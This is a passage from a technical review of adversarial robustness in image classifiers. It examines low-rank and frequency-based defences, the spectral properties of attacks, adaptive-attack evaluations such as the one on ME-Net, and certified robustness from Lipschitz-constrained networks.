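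For ordinary networks on MNIST and ImageNet, the decision boundary was close in the low frequencies and far away in the high ones. On CIFAR-10 the distances were more even. To test whether the pattern came from the data or the architecture, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on "flipped" images, with the low and high frequencies exchanged. These images look like noise to a person, but a ResNet-50 trained on flipped ImageNet reached 68.12 percent accuracy, compared with 76.15 percent for one trained on ordinary images. On MNIST and ImageNet the distances also flipped, though not exactly, so that the boundary was now close in the high frequencies. The direction in which a network is vulnerable therefore depends strongly on where the training data contain useful features.

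The flip changes neither of the two spectra. If D is the DCT matrix and J reverses the order of the rows, a flipped image is

A′ = QAQ, where Q = DᵀJD

Q is orthogonal, so applying it leaves each image's singular values unchanged. It also rotates or reflects the whole pixel space, which preserves the variances along the principal directions and therefore the dataset spectrum (own derivation).

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also trained networks adversarially on both versions. They adapted PGD to the flipped images so that the attacker could choose from the same set of perturbations. The table shows accuracy without an attack and under an attack whose perturbations have an ℓ2 norm of at most 1 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for MNIST.

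| Adversarially trained network | Clean accuracy, original → flipped | Robust accuracy, original → flipped |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 73.8% → 71.4% | 50.2% → 35.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.2% → 73.6% | 52.4% → 37.2% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 82.9% → 78.3% | 54.9% → 42.3% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.3% → 98.3% | 76.0% → 74.7% |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 98.9% → 98.8% | 80.3% → 82.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the flip lowered robust accuracy by 13 to 15 percentage points, and clean accuracy by less. The flip changes neither spectrum, so neither can explain the difference. A likely reason is that small filters and pooling suit images in which neighbouring pixels are similar, and flipping destroys this similarity. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues didn't tune the training for flipped images, so better settings might narrow the gap. On MNIST, the flip made little difference.

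### Removing the high frequencies

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues kept only the lowest 16×16 of the 32×32 frequencies in the CIFAR-10 training images, which limits each colour channel to rank 16. A DenseNet-121 trained on these smoothed images classified 89.67 percent of the original test images correctly, about 3 percentage points fewer than one trained on the original images. Its decision boundary had moved far from the images in the high-frequency directions. A few more epochs of training on the smoothed images had the same effect on an ordinary network. Without this extra training, an ordinary network classified only 27.45 percent of smoothed test images correctly.

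This confirms that changing the spectrum of the training images can change a network's sensitivity, but only in some directions. An attacker free to use any frequency will choose the low ones, where the network still needs a boundary to tell the classes apart. This may be why training on rank-10 and rank-20 images helped so little on CIFAR-10 in the experiments of Jere and colleagues. The same explanation fits their better ImageNet result less well, since ordinary ImageNet networks already have distant boundaries in the high frequencies. However, a rank-30 approximation of a large photograph also removes a good deal of medium-sized detail.

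The result seems to contradict Melamed and colleagues, who found that networks are especially sensitive along directions in which the training images do not vary. The smoothed images had no variance in the high frequencies, yet the network hardly responded to those frequencies. The difference may come from the convolutional filters, which learn from patches, or from regularization, one of the remedies Melamed and colleagues propose. With the training settings Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues list, regularization alone would shrink an unused weight to less than 0.01% of its initial value (own calculation).

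Networks lose and regain these boundaries easily. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of low-frequency and high-frequency versions of CIFAR-10, and it classified 57 percent of the high-frequency test images correctly. After 30 more epochs on low-frequency images alone, its accuracy on the high-frequency images fell to 10 percent, the same as random guessing. Another 30 epochs on the mixture raised it to 59 percent.

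Adversarial training has a similar effect without any filtering. On all three datasets, it moved the decision boundary farther from the images, mostly in the high frequencies, even though the perturbations used to train the CIFAR-10 network were concentrated in the low frequencies. This fits the finding by Jere and colleagues that adversarially trained networks do well on low-rank images.

### A small change in the data can switch the features

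An altered training set may also change which features a network uses. A synthetic experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues shows that this change can be abrupt. Their data have 100 dimensions, only two of which depend on the class. Along the first, the classes lie at ε and −ε, so a straight boundary separates them. Along the second, the classes alternate at intervals of 10, so separating them requires a boundary between each pair of neighbours. The other 98 dimensions contain only noise.

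When ε was below 0.2, the network used the alternating pattern and made almost no use of the first direction. Above 0.5, it switched to the first direction. Test accuracy was 100 percent in both cases, but robustness differed greatly. A boundary halfway between the alternating groups is 5 away from every point, while a boundary between the two sides of the first direction is only about 0.5 away at the switch (own calculation). A slight increase in variance along a minor direction was enough to make the network rely on a much more fragile feature.

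When Jere and colleagues remove small singular values, they may also remove fragile features of this kind. Training on low-rank images could then make a network more robust simply because some easy but fragile features are gone. Another alteration might change the singular values in the same way but leave those features in place, as flipping the frequencies does.

### Training on blurred images

Blurring also steepens the decay of singular values in photographs. In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Shah and Raj (2023) imitated human peripheral vision with a method called R-Blur. It adds random noise to an image, then blurs it and reduces its colour, with both effects growing stronger away from a chosen point of focus. The network receives these images both in training and in use, and the attacker computes gradients through the whole process.

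On ImageNet, R-Blur raised accuracy under a self-tuning version of PGD from 0.1 to 17.2 percent and lowered clean accuracy from 70.3 to 60.5 percent. Adversarial training reached 43.5 percent under attack and 61.3 percent on clean images. Shah and Raj also certified part of R-Blur's gain by classifying each image under 100,000 random draws of noise, which gives a statistical guarantee that small perturbations can't change the majority label. A version trained without noise kept more than half the full version's certified accuracy, so the blur and the loss of colour also contribute.

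Blurring the whole image evenly improved robustness only very slightly in Shah and Raj's tests on ten classes of 224-pixel photographs. Their Gaussian blur had a standard deviation of 10.5 pixels, which halves the strength of a wave that repeats four times across the picture and leaves 0.2 percent of one that repeats twelve times (own calculation). If a steep spectrum were itself protective, such a strong blur should have helped much more. The noise added during training contributed most to the robustness of R-Blur, followed by the uneven blur. Classifying each image with several points of focus also helped.

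Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, gradually changed the images during training, from blurred, faint and nearly colourless pictures, like those a newborn sees, to sharp ones. They simulated low contrast sensitivity by applying a threshold to the Fourier components, which is closer to removing weak patterns than to blurring. They report that the full programme made networks more resistant to adversarial attacks. When they tested its parts separately, they measured shape bias, the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when its texture suggests a different class. Gradually sharpening the images raised shape bias only from 0.34 to 0.41, whereas gradually increasing contrast sensitivity raised it to 0.73, and all three changes together raised it to 0.85. Shape bias isn't a measure of robustness,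 so these figures can't be used to tell which part of the programme protects against attacks.

### Steepening the dataset spectrum

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, altered the spectrum of the dataset instead of the singular values of single images. In one version, they kept only the principal directions with the largest variances. In another, which they call anti-whitening, they multiplied each image's component along a direction of variance λ by λ^(c/2), which changes the variance to λ^(1+c). With c = 2, a direction that had a tenth of the largest variance before the transformation has a thousandth of the largest variance after it. They retrained the classifiers on the transformed data and applied the same transformation to every test image.

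Both versions discourage a linear classifier from relying on the small-variance directions that make it easy to attack. Training on anti-whitened data is equivalent to multiplying the penalty on a squared weight by λ^(−c), so with c = 1, the same weight is penalized 100 times as much in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

On MNIST, keeping 80 of the 784 directions reduced the success rate of the best possible ℓ2 attack of length 0.5 on a linear classifier from 99 to 20 percent, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. In a fully connected network with two hidden layers, keeping 40 directions reduced the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack at length 1 from about 65 to 29.5 percent. Bhagoji and colleagues also compared anti-whitening with dropping directions under a one-step attack and found that it worked about as well. In all these tests, the attacker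 knew about the transformation.

Bhagoji and colleagues found that removing directions from the data made a convolutional network only marginally more robust. They suspect that the transformation discards local information that the filters need. Another possible reason is that the filters depend more on the spectrum of image patches than on that of whole images. The dataset's spectrum can therefore matter a great deal for linear and fully connected classifiers, even if altering it does little to protect a convolutional one.

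### Flattening the spectrum slows learning

Whitening does the opposite by evening out the variances. Photographs remain recognisable after the common form of whitening that *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) describes. A related method changes each image's Fourier coefficients. Each coefficient has an amplitude, which is the strength of a wave, and a phase, which is the wave's position. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026), Ricci, Merger and Goldt set all the amplitudes to one and left the phases unchanged. This flattens the dataset spectrum completely if the images have the same statistics at every position, because the spectrum then consists of the average squared amplitudes.

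An image's Fourier amplitudes don't determine its singular values. Apart from a scale factor, an image has the same singular values as the matrix of its Fourier coefficients, which depend on phase as well as amplitude. A single white pixel on black has equal amplitudes at all frequencies and rank one, while an image with equal amplitudes and random phases typically looks like noise, and its singular values decay slowly.

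Ricci and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish photographs of cotton from photographs of lace. The network took much longer to start learning when the images had flat amplitudes. The researchers then gave the lace images the amplitudes of the cotton images, so that only the phases distinguished the two classes. The network still learned these images much faster than the flattened ones. A ResNet-18 showed the same pattern on ten broad ImageNet categories and on CIFAR-100.

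They also proved a result for a single artificial neuron that sees each example once. If the data have a flat spectrum and the two classes differ only in the phase of one wave, the neuron needs on the order of N³ examples to begin to detect the difference, where N is the number of pixels. For a 32×32 greyscale image, that is about a billion examples, ignoring constants and logarithms (own calculation). They conjecture that a number roughly proportional to N is enough when a few directions dominate the data, as in natural images.

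Ricci and colleagues measured how fast networks learn and did not test their robustness. Their results suggest that, after the same number of training steps, a network trained on flattened images may have learned less, so a fair comparison of robustness would need to train both networks to a similar accuracy. It would also need to fix whether the attacker changes the images before or after whitening, because whitening can amplify changes made to the original pixels. In the earlier example of 3×3 patches, whitening would make a perturbation along the roughest pattern about 84 times larger relative to one along the flattest (own calculation).

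## Do adversarial perturbations sit in the small singular values, and does removing those values help?

A defender can clean each image before the network classifies it, instead of retraining the network. If adversarial perturbations lie mainly in the patterns with small singular values, deleting those patterns should remove the perturbation and leave the picture almost intact. Perturbations do stand out most there, but so does random noise, because a photograph has very little weight in its small singular values. Deleting these patterns restores much of a network's accuracy against attackers who don't account for the deletion, but it has protected networks far less against attacks designed to overcome it.

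### Attacks flatten the decay only slightly

Ong and colleagues attacked their 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the slopes again. Before the attacks, the slopes averaged −0.072, with a standard deviation of 0.019 across photographs.

| Change to the photographs | Network's accuracy | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack (FGM), ℓ∞ / ℓ2 | 25% / 25% | −0.068 / −0.067 |
| Iterated gradient attack (BIM), ℓ∞ / ℓ2 | 1.6% / 1.4% | −0.069 / −0.068 |
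| Carlini–Wagner | 17% | −0.067 |
| DeepFool | 13.4% | −0.066 |
| Universal perturbation, ℓ∞ / ℓ2 | 19.6% / 19.6% | −0.068 / −0.068 |
| Adversarial patch | 0% | −0.062 |
| 30% random noise | not given | −0.061 |

Every attack flattened the average slope, but by less than one standard deviation. With 1,000 photographs, the average has a standard error of only about 0.0006 (own calculation), so the shift is probably real. But it is too small for the slope of a single photograph to show whether it was attacked.

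The size of the shift in slope also has little to do with how much accuracy the network loses. BIM in the ℓ∞ norm changed the slope least, yet it left the network with less than 2 percent accuracy. The patch changed the slope most, but it covers part of the photograph with a different picture, and the ℓ2 norm of that change was 64 percent of the photograph's, compared with about 8 percent for the other attacks. The 30 percent noise also changed the slope more than those other attacks did, but if its strength is measured on the same scale, it was about four times as strong. Its larger effect therefore doesn't show that noise flattens the decay more than an attack of equal strength.

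### Small singular values change most in relative terms

Two later papers examined the singular values one by one. To a first approximation, a perturbation E changes the image's j-th singular value by

uⱼᵀEvⱼ

which is the amount of E that lies along the image's own j-th pattern. Suppose this amount is 0.1 for every pattern. A singular value of 100 then changes by 0.1 percent and one of 0.5 changes by 20 percent. Relative changes are therefore largest among the small singular values even if the perturbation favours no part of the spectrum.

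Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024), in *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, plotted relative changes for PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, averaged over 5,000 images. The attacks mostly affected the smaller singular values, and they inferred that the perturbations have approximately low rank. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, drew the same conclusion from PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks on two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. They found that about 70 percent of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80 percent on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs.

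The conclusion doesn't follow from these measurements. In the earlier 2×2 image with 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal, brightening both black pixels by 0.01 changes the image's singular values by only 0.0002 (own calculation), even though the perturbation has full rank, with two singular values of 0.01. So a perturbation of any rank can leave most of an image's singular values nearly unchanged.

### Perturbations are more concentrated than noise

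A better test is to decompose the perturbation itself, as Liu and colleagues did for Carlini–Wagner attacks on 1,000 images. They kept only the largest 20 percent of each perturbation's singular values, and the median ℓ2 length rose from 2.27 to 2.44. Truncation alone can only shorten a perturbation, so 2.44 is presumably the length at which the truncated perturbation fooled the network again.

If the network is roughly linear near the image, this increase of 7 percent means that the largest 20 percent of singular values accounted for about 87 percent of the perturbation's squared length. The same share of singular values accounts for about 54 percent in a square image of pure noise, and more than 99 percent in a 224-pixel photograph whose singular values decay at the average rate Ong and colleagues measured (own calculations). By this estimate, the perturbations are more concentrated in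 the largest singular values than noise is, but much less than photographs are.

Savostianova and colleagues tested whether an attack needs more than a few patterns by restricting PGD to perturbations of a chosen rank, with the same ℓ2 length as an ordinary PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, perturbations with 10 percent of full rank, about three patterns per colour channel, left an ordinary network's prediction unchanged for 8 percent of the images, compared with 1.8 percent for unrestricted PGD. At 50 percent of full rank, there was no difference. Against eight adversarially trained networks, the share of unchanged predictions was two to six percentage points higher with attacks at 10 percent of full rank than with unrestricted attacks. Computing an ordinary PGD perturbation and then keeping only its largest patterns worked about as well as searching for a low-rank perturbation from the start. This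 suggests that the few largest patterns of an ordinary perturbation cause most of its effect on the network's predictions.

Low-rank attacks looked much stronger when Savostianova and colleagues gave all the perturbations the same nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the low-rank attack then left 72 percent of predictions unchanged, compared with 85 percent for the unrestricted attack. But matching nuclear norms allows the low-rank attack a longer perturbation. A perturbation spread evenly over 3 patterns is about 3.3 times as long as one spread evenly over 32 patterns with the same nuclear norm (own calculation). Comparing perturbations of equal length is fairer for judging how many patterns an attacker needs.

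Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that perturbations have low rank, but by "rank" they mean the dimension of the subspace that contains the perturbations. A network with C classes has C scores, each with one gradient at a given image. Any first-order attack step is a weighted sum of these gradients, so it lies in a subspace of at most C dimensions, out of perhaps 150,000. This doesn't limit the rank of the perturbation as a matrix. For example, a two-class linear classifier with random weights always has the same best direction of attack, so its perturbations lie in a one-dimensional subspace. Arranged as an image, that direction is noise and has full rank. Even if the bound did apply to matrix rank, it wouldn't restrict it on ImageNet, where the bound is 1,000 and no channel of a 224-pixel image can have a rank above 224.

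### A low-rank perturbation can sit among the small values

Entezari (2020), in *TENSORSHIELD*, places adversarial perturbations in the "high-rank components" of an image, meaning the patterns with the smallest singular values. Such perturbations can also have low rank, as others claim, because a perturbation's rank is the number of patterns needed to build it, not where it falls in the image's spectrum.

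A 28×28 image with a vertical edge, 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right, has a single nonzero singular value, 16.3. A checkerboard perturbation that alternately brightens and darkens the pixels by 0.03, just under 8/255, also has rank one, with a singular value of 0.84. Its pattern is orthogonal to that of the edge in both rows and columns, so the perturbed image has exactly these two nonzero singular values (own calculations). The perturbation has the lowest possible rank and the highest possible frequency, and its singular value is the second largest in the image. The rank-1 approximation therefore removes it completely, while the rank-2 approximation keeps all of it.

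A low-rank perturbation is harder to remove by truncation. Changing every pixel of a 224×224 channel by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 7.0. Its singular values are no larger than about 0.94 if the changes are random noise, but a rank-one pattern has a single singular value of 7.0 (own calculations). That pattern may rank above many of the photograph's own patterns, and truncating enough to delete it would delete those too. The low-rank attacks of Savostianova and colleagues therefore suggest that truncation will work less well against an attacker who knows about it, although they didn't test their attacks against a truncating defence.

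Some attacks add nothing to the small singular values. Suppose an image is black on one side of a vertical edge and white on the other. If an attacker moves the edge by one pixel, the rows are still identical, so the image still has rank one, and truncation at any rank leaves the altered image unchanged. The attack stAdv uses smooth deformations of this general kind, and Ong and colleagues acknowledge that it contrasts with their theory that attacks make images rougher. They don't report the slope of the deformed images. They had to reduce the weight of stAdv's smoothness penalty from 10⁻² on MNIST to 10⁻⁶ on ImageNet, and conclude from this that smooth deformations are much harder to find for complex images.

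### High frequencies are easy to drown out

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) makes the same comparison between image and perturbation by frequency. It averages the squared Fourier coefficients over all waves of the same frequency, whatever their direction, and divides the image's average by the perturbation's. This signal-to-noise ratio fell steeply towards high frequencies for several attacks, including FGSM and PGD, and for ordinary corruptions such as white noise.

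Luo suggests that the fall comes mainly from the photographs. Their energy drops roughly as a power of the frequency, while the energy of many perturbations doesn't. White noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so the ratio for white noise falls exactly as fast as the photograph's energy. A low ratio at high frequencies therefore doesn't mean that the perturbation is concentrated there. Luo also used strong perturbations, with 10 percent of the image's energy, or 32 percent of its Euclidean norm (own calculation).

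A low ratio also does not show which frequencies are most useful to an attacker, because that depends on the network and its training data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that ordinary ImageNet networks have their nearest decision boundary in the low frequencies. A filter that removes only high frequencies would therefore do little to block an attacker's best directions.

Luo measured which frequencies networks rely on by dividing the frequencies into eight bands, removing the bands in every possible combination, and calculating each band's average contribution to correct predictions. Networks that relied more on low frequencies tended to change their predictions less under FGSM and PGD attacks. But the score used in this comparison gives each band 0.75 times the weight of the band below it, and Luo chose 0.75 because it gave the best correlation with robustness, so the correlation is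 partly a result of tuning.

### Smoothing, JPEG and the slope

Ong and colleagues use the slope to explain why some ways of cleaning an image work better than others. Six methods that they class as spatial smoothing steepened the average slope to between −0.079 and −0.089. These methods range from a median filter to image quilting, which rebuilds a photograph from patches of other images. Using fewer brightness levels barely changed the slope, which was −0.071 for 16 levels and −0.069 for 8. JPEG compression also had little effect, with slopes of −0.072 at quality 75, −0.073 at 25 and −0.071 at 5.

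They didn't measure how much accuracy any of these methods restored, and relied instead on earlier studies in which smoothing gave more protection. JPEG is a better test of their explanation, because it should hardly help if they are right. Entezari's experiments include SLQ, a defence that compresses the image at four JPEG qualities and chooses one at random for each block of 8×8 pixels. Under the PGD attack, SLQ raised a ResNet's accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 11.1 to 44.6 percent. Mixing qualities could affect the slope differently from a single quality, but such a large improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that steepening the slope is what protects an image.

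A likely reason is that the slope covers only the 5th to 25th singular values, which in a 299-pixel photograph describe fairly coarse content. JPEG mainly discards finer detail, so it can remove much of a perturbation without affecting the slope.

### A detector with selected images

Ong and colleagues also used singular values to detect attacks. Their algorithm sorts an image's singular values into bins, merges the patterns whose values share a bin, and rebuilds the image. Each merged pattern gets the sum of the original singular values and the average of their singular vectors, rescaled to length one. Widely spaced singular values stay in separate bins and don't change, but a perturbation flattens the tail, which makes the values there more likely to share a bin. The detector reports an attack if the ℓ2 distance between the rebuilt image and the input exceeds 1,000.

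The detection rate ranged from 93.2 percent for DeepFool to 99.7 percent for FGM, BIM and universal perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm. However, these rates apply to only 337 of the 1,000 photographs, which Ong and colleagues chose because the algorithm rebuilt them with an error below 1,000 before any attack. The detector therefore can't raise a false alarm on the unattacked versions of these photographs. It would have flagged the other 663 as attacked even before any attack. Ong and colleagues do say that the method works best on images with simple structure and that cluttered scenes may need smoothing or cropping first.

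Merging also damages an image more than its justification suggests, because the algorithm replaces two patterns with one. Ong and colleagues justify the averaging by noting that equal singular values allow more than one valid decomposition, but every valid decomposition keeps both patterns. For two patterns of equal weight σ, the merged pattern differs from their sum by σ√2, the same error as deleting both. For three equal patterns, merging produces about 1.4 times the error of deletion (own calculations). The detector therefore measures roughly how much of an image lies in parts of its spectrum where the singular values are close together. The attacks in this test had norms between 3.7 and 7.1 percent of the image's norm, while the average reconstruction error for the selected photographs was apparently about 1 percent. Random noise of the same strength as the attacks would probably trigger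 the detector too.

### Low-rank images without retraining

TensorShield deletes the small singular values directly. It computes a low-rank tensor-train approximation of each image and passes the result to an unchanged network. Entezari tested it on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and attacks whose perturbations were limited to 4, presumably out of 255 brightness levels. Truncating each image to rank 40 raised accuracy from 11.1 to 49.8 percent under PGD and from 18.4 to 42.3 percent under FGSM, both well above the results for SLQ.

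Decomposing five images together, as one array with four indices, gave slightly higher accuracies of 51.5 and 43.6 percent. Entezari attributes this to a batch revealing structure common to the perturbations. But the two versions also keep different ranks, so the small difference could come from how much detail each one keeps.

Entezari doesn't report how much this defence lowers accuracy on unattacked photographs. Ong and colleagues measured this kind of loss when they tested tensor decompositions for storing images. With a tensor-train version about half the size of the original, Inception v3's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs dropped from 74.8 to 65.5 percent. On CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped less, from 85.8 to 83.3 percent. They hadn't retrained the network in either case.

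The larger problem is that the attacks targeted only the network. Entezari reports no attack that accounts for the truncation. One version of TensorShield chooses the rank at random to make such an attack harder, but its accuracy under the same PGD attack was one to three percentage points lower than with a fixed rank. According to Wedin's bound, truncation can enlarge a perturbation when it cuts between two close singular values. An attacker who knows the cut-off could look for perturbations that exploit this.

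### Attacks that take the defence into account

Researchers have examined ME-Net, a low-rank defence from 2019, much more thoroughly. It discards random pixels and fills the gaps by estimating a low-rank matrix from the rest. The network takes the rebuilt images as input during both training and use. One version estimates the matrix with universal singular value thresholding, which keeps only the singular values above a threshold. Another minimises the nuclear norm.

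Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, retested ME-Net and twelve other defences, nearly all of which had already withstood their inventors' tailored attacks. Stronger attacks brought the accuracy of all thirteen substantially below the figures originally reported. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the thresholding version of ME-Net had an accuracy of 35 percent under an attack like the one in its original evaluation. An attack that accounted for the defence more fully lowered this to 15 percent, and the nuclear-norm version had an accuracy of 13 percent.

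ME-Net combined with adversarial training was 50 percent accurate under the original type of attack and 32 percent accurate under the improved one. The same network design reaches more than 40 percent with adversarial training alone, so adding the low-rank step made the network less robust. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the attack used during training was too weak to produce the worst cases.

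They also found that, on CIFAR-10, thresholding left the image almost unchanged, with the missing pixels still missing, so the low-rank reconstruction can't have contributed much to whatever robustness this version had. Some of that robustness came from training. When they removed the preprocessing and attacked the network alone, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10 percent. That is no better than guessing among ten classes, but an attack usually drives an ordinary network's accuracy close to zero.

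Training on altered images might make a network smoother, even if altering images at test time adds little. Luo trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images with high frequencies filtered out. Networks whose training images kept more of these frequencies had a larger maximum gradient norm over 500 validation images and a larger upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The experiments didn't measure margins or test attacks, so they don't show how much robustness the smoother networks gained.

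### Low-rank completion since ME-Net

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Structure-Preserving Progressive Low-rank Image Completion for Defending Adversarial Attacks*, modified ME-Net's approach. They fixed a random half of the pixels, estimated the other half so that the image had low rank, and then swapped the roles of the two halves. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was highest when they reduced the images from rank 32 to rank 8. Lower ranks removed too much of the image.

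The method also penalises squared differences between neighbouring pixels. In a test on SVHN without retraining the network, leaving out this penalty lowered accuracy under PGD from 63.6 to 54.6 percent. An image's singular values don't depend on which rows or columns are neighbours, so this part of the benefit comes from spatial smoothing, not low rank.

The results depended heavily on what the attacker knew. With a retrained network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD was 92.2 percent when the attacker knew neither the network nor the defence, and 68.5 percent when the attacker knew both. Even the second figure may overstate robustness, because the attack used only seven steps and Zhao and colleagues don't say whether it allowed for the random choice of pixels. They report 59.8 percent for ME-Net under the same kind of attack. Attacks by Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced ME-Net's accuracy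 to 15 percent or less, though the versions tested may differ.

### Purification with tensor networks

Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*, observe that an accurate low-rank approximation of an attacked image also reproduces the perturbation. Their method, tensor network purification, shrinks the image by averaging blocks of pixels, fits a tensor train to the small version, and then enlarges the result step by step. At each size, it fits the image again, but keeps the fit close to the enlarged coarse version and allows a limited mismatch with the input to avoid reproducing the perturbation.

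Starting with a smaller image can help because averaging each block of b×b pixels divides the typical size of independent random errors by b and leaves gradual changes in brightness almost unaltered. Averaging also leaves a smooth perturbation almost unaltered, so how much of a perturbation it removes depends on the perturbation's frequencies, not its rank.

Lin and colleagues compared their method with ordinary tensor decompositions on CIFAR-10, using the same conventionally trained network. The reconstruction error in the table is measured on clean images, relative to their brightness.

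| Preprocessing | Reconstruction error | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.7% | 0% |
| Tensor ring | 0.017 | 94.3% | 1.0% |
| Tensor train | 0.051 | 87.3% | 36.1% |
| Quantized tensor ring | 0.061 | 83.4% | 49.4% |
| Quantized tensor train | 0.061 | 84.6% | 51.6% |
| Coarse-to-fine tensor train (PuTT) | 0.063 | 80.9% | 44.1% |
| Tensor network purification | 0.064 | 82.2% | 55.3% |

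The quantized versions split each side of the image into powers of two, which turns a 32×32 channel into an array with five indices. The tensor ring reproduced the images almost perfectly and gave almost no protection. The other methods protected the network only by discarding so much detail that its accuracy on clean images fell by 7 to 14 percentage points. The new method had the highest accuracy under attack, but by only about four points over the plain quantized tensor train. Lin and colleagues tested on 512 images, so the accuracy of each of these two methods has a standard error of about two points (own calculation).

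Accuracy after purification also depended heavily on the classifier. With a ResNet-50, another conventionally trained network, accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack was 73.2 percent instead of 55.3. With an adversarially trained network, purification raised accuracy by about five points, from 67.7 to 72.9 percent, and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, the method reached 42.8 percent, compared with 40.9 percent for a leading method that cleans images with a pretrained generative model. That difference is smaller than the standard error of the 42.8 percent figure.

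This evaluation is much stronger than TensorShield's. Lin and colleagues used AutoAttack and a version of PGD intended for randomised defences. They argue that their method is hard to attack because it has no fixed parameters and solves a new optimisation problem for every image. This also makes its robustness hard to measure, since the method may only be depriving attacks of useful gradients. AutoAttack is also the same for every defence, whereas Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen cases that nobody can automate adaptive attacks and that each defence needs its own.

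## How much protection does a smooth network function give?

A limit on how fast a network's scores can change guarantees that small perturbations won't cause a misclassification, provided that the correct class has a sufficient margin. Cleaning an image gives no such guarantee, because a better attack may defeat a defence that stopped earlier ones. Networks built around this guarantee now withstand every sufficiently small ℓ2 perturbation on most CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network's robustness depends on how fast its scores change near an image, and the size of its weights is a poor guide to that.

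### From a margin to a guaranteed distance

Let F be a network's vector of class scores, L its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant and m the lead of the predicted class y over the runner-up at an image x. The lead over any class j is F_y − F_j, which is the dot product of F with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so a perturbation δ can reduce the lead by at most √2·L·‖δ‖. Every lead is at least m to begin with, so no perturbation shorter than

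m / (√2 · L)

can change the label. Brau and colleagues call this distance a certificate. If both the change in the image and the change in the scores use the ℓ∞ norm, the √2 becomes a 2.

Suppose a network with L = 1 gives a CIFAR-10 photograph a score of 0.8 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and lower scores for all other classes. The margin is 0.5 and the certificate is 0.35. An attacker who spreads a change of that length evenly over all 3,072 pixel values can alter each by only about 1.6/255. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the margin to 5 and L to 10, so the certificate is still 0.35 (own calculations).

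Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 is enough to eliminate it. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 is certified against perturbations of up to about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of 0.34. The ordinary network's margin is 30 times larger, yet its decision boundary is less than a third as far away. To lose its margin over such a short distance, it must have a local Lipschitz constant of at least about 100 (own calculations).

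The derivation uses only the scores at x and at the perturbed image, so it also works with a local constant, as long as that constant holds throughout a ball around x and the certified distance doesn't extend beyond the ball. A small gradient at x isn't enough, because the scores could change quickly a little further away. The certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same within the certified distance, so a misclassified image keeps its wrong label there.

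### Networks with a built-in limit

The product of the layers' constants usually overestimates L by too much to give a useful certificate. Lipschitz-constrained networks avoid this by giving every layer a constant of at most 1, so the whole network's constant is also at most 1. Many of them use orthogonal weight matrices, whose singular values all equal 1. Such a layer neither amplifies a perturbation nor shrinks the differences between images that the margins depend on.

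ReLU fits this design badly because it discards negative values. Brau and colleagues explain that plain stacks of ReLU layers with limited weights can't represent even the absolute value |x| without shrinking the gradient. Some designs therefore sort their activations or take absolute values, and others add each layer's input to its output. Training must also enlarge the margins, because a network with a valid constant of 1 can still have certificates close to zero. A common loss function penalizes the network for every image whose margin doesn't exceed √2 times the desired distance.

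*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach up to two billion parameters. It keeps the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training. It is not a convolutional network, because it replaces convolutions with shifts that move some feature maps by one pixel. The paper proves that when pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the opposite one, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. BRONet, a convolutional design from 2025, does nearly as well. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each network classifies correctly and certifies at three ℓ2 distances.

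| Network | Extra generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 57.0 percent and a certified accuracy of 41.2 percent at a distance of 0.14. A version trained for a distance of 1 has a clean accuracy of 41.0 percent and a certified accuracy of 22.4 percent.

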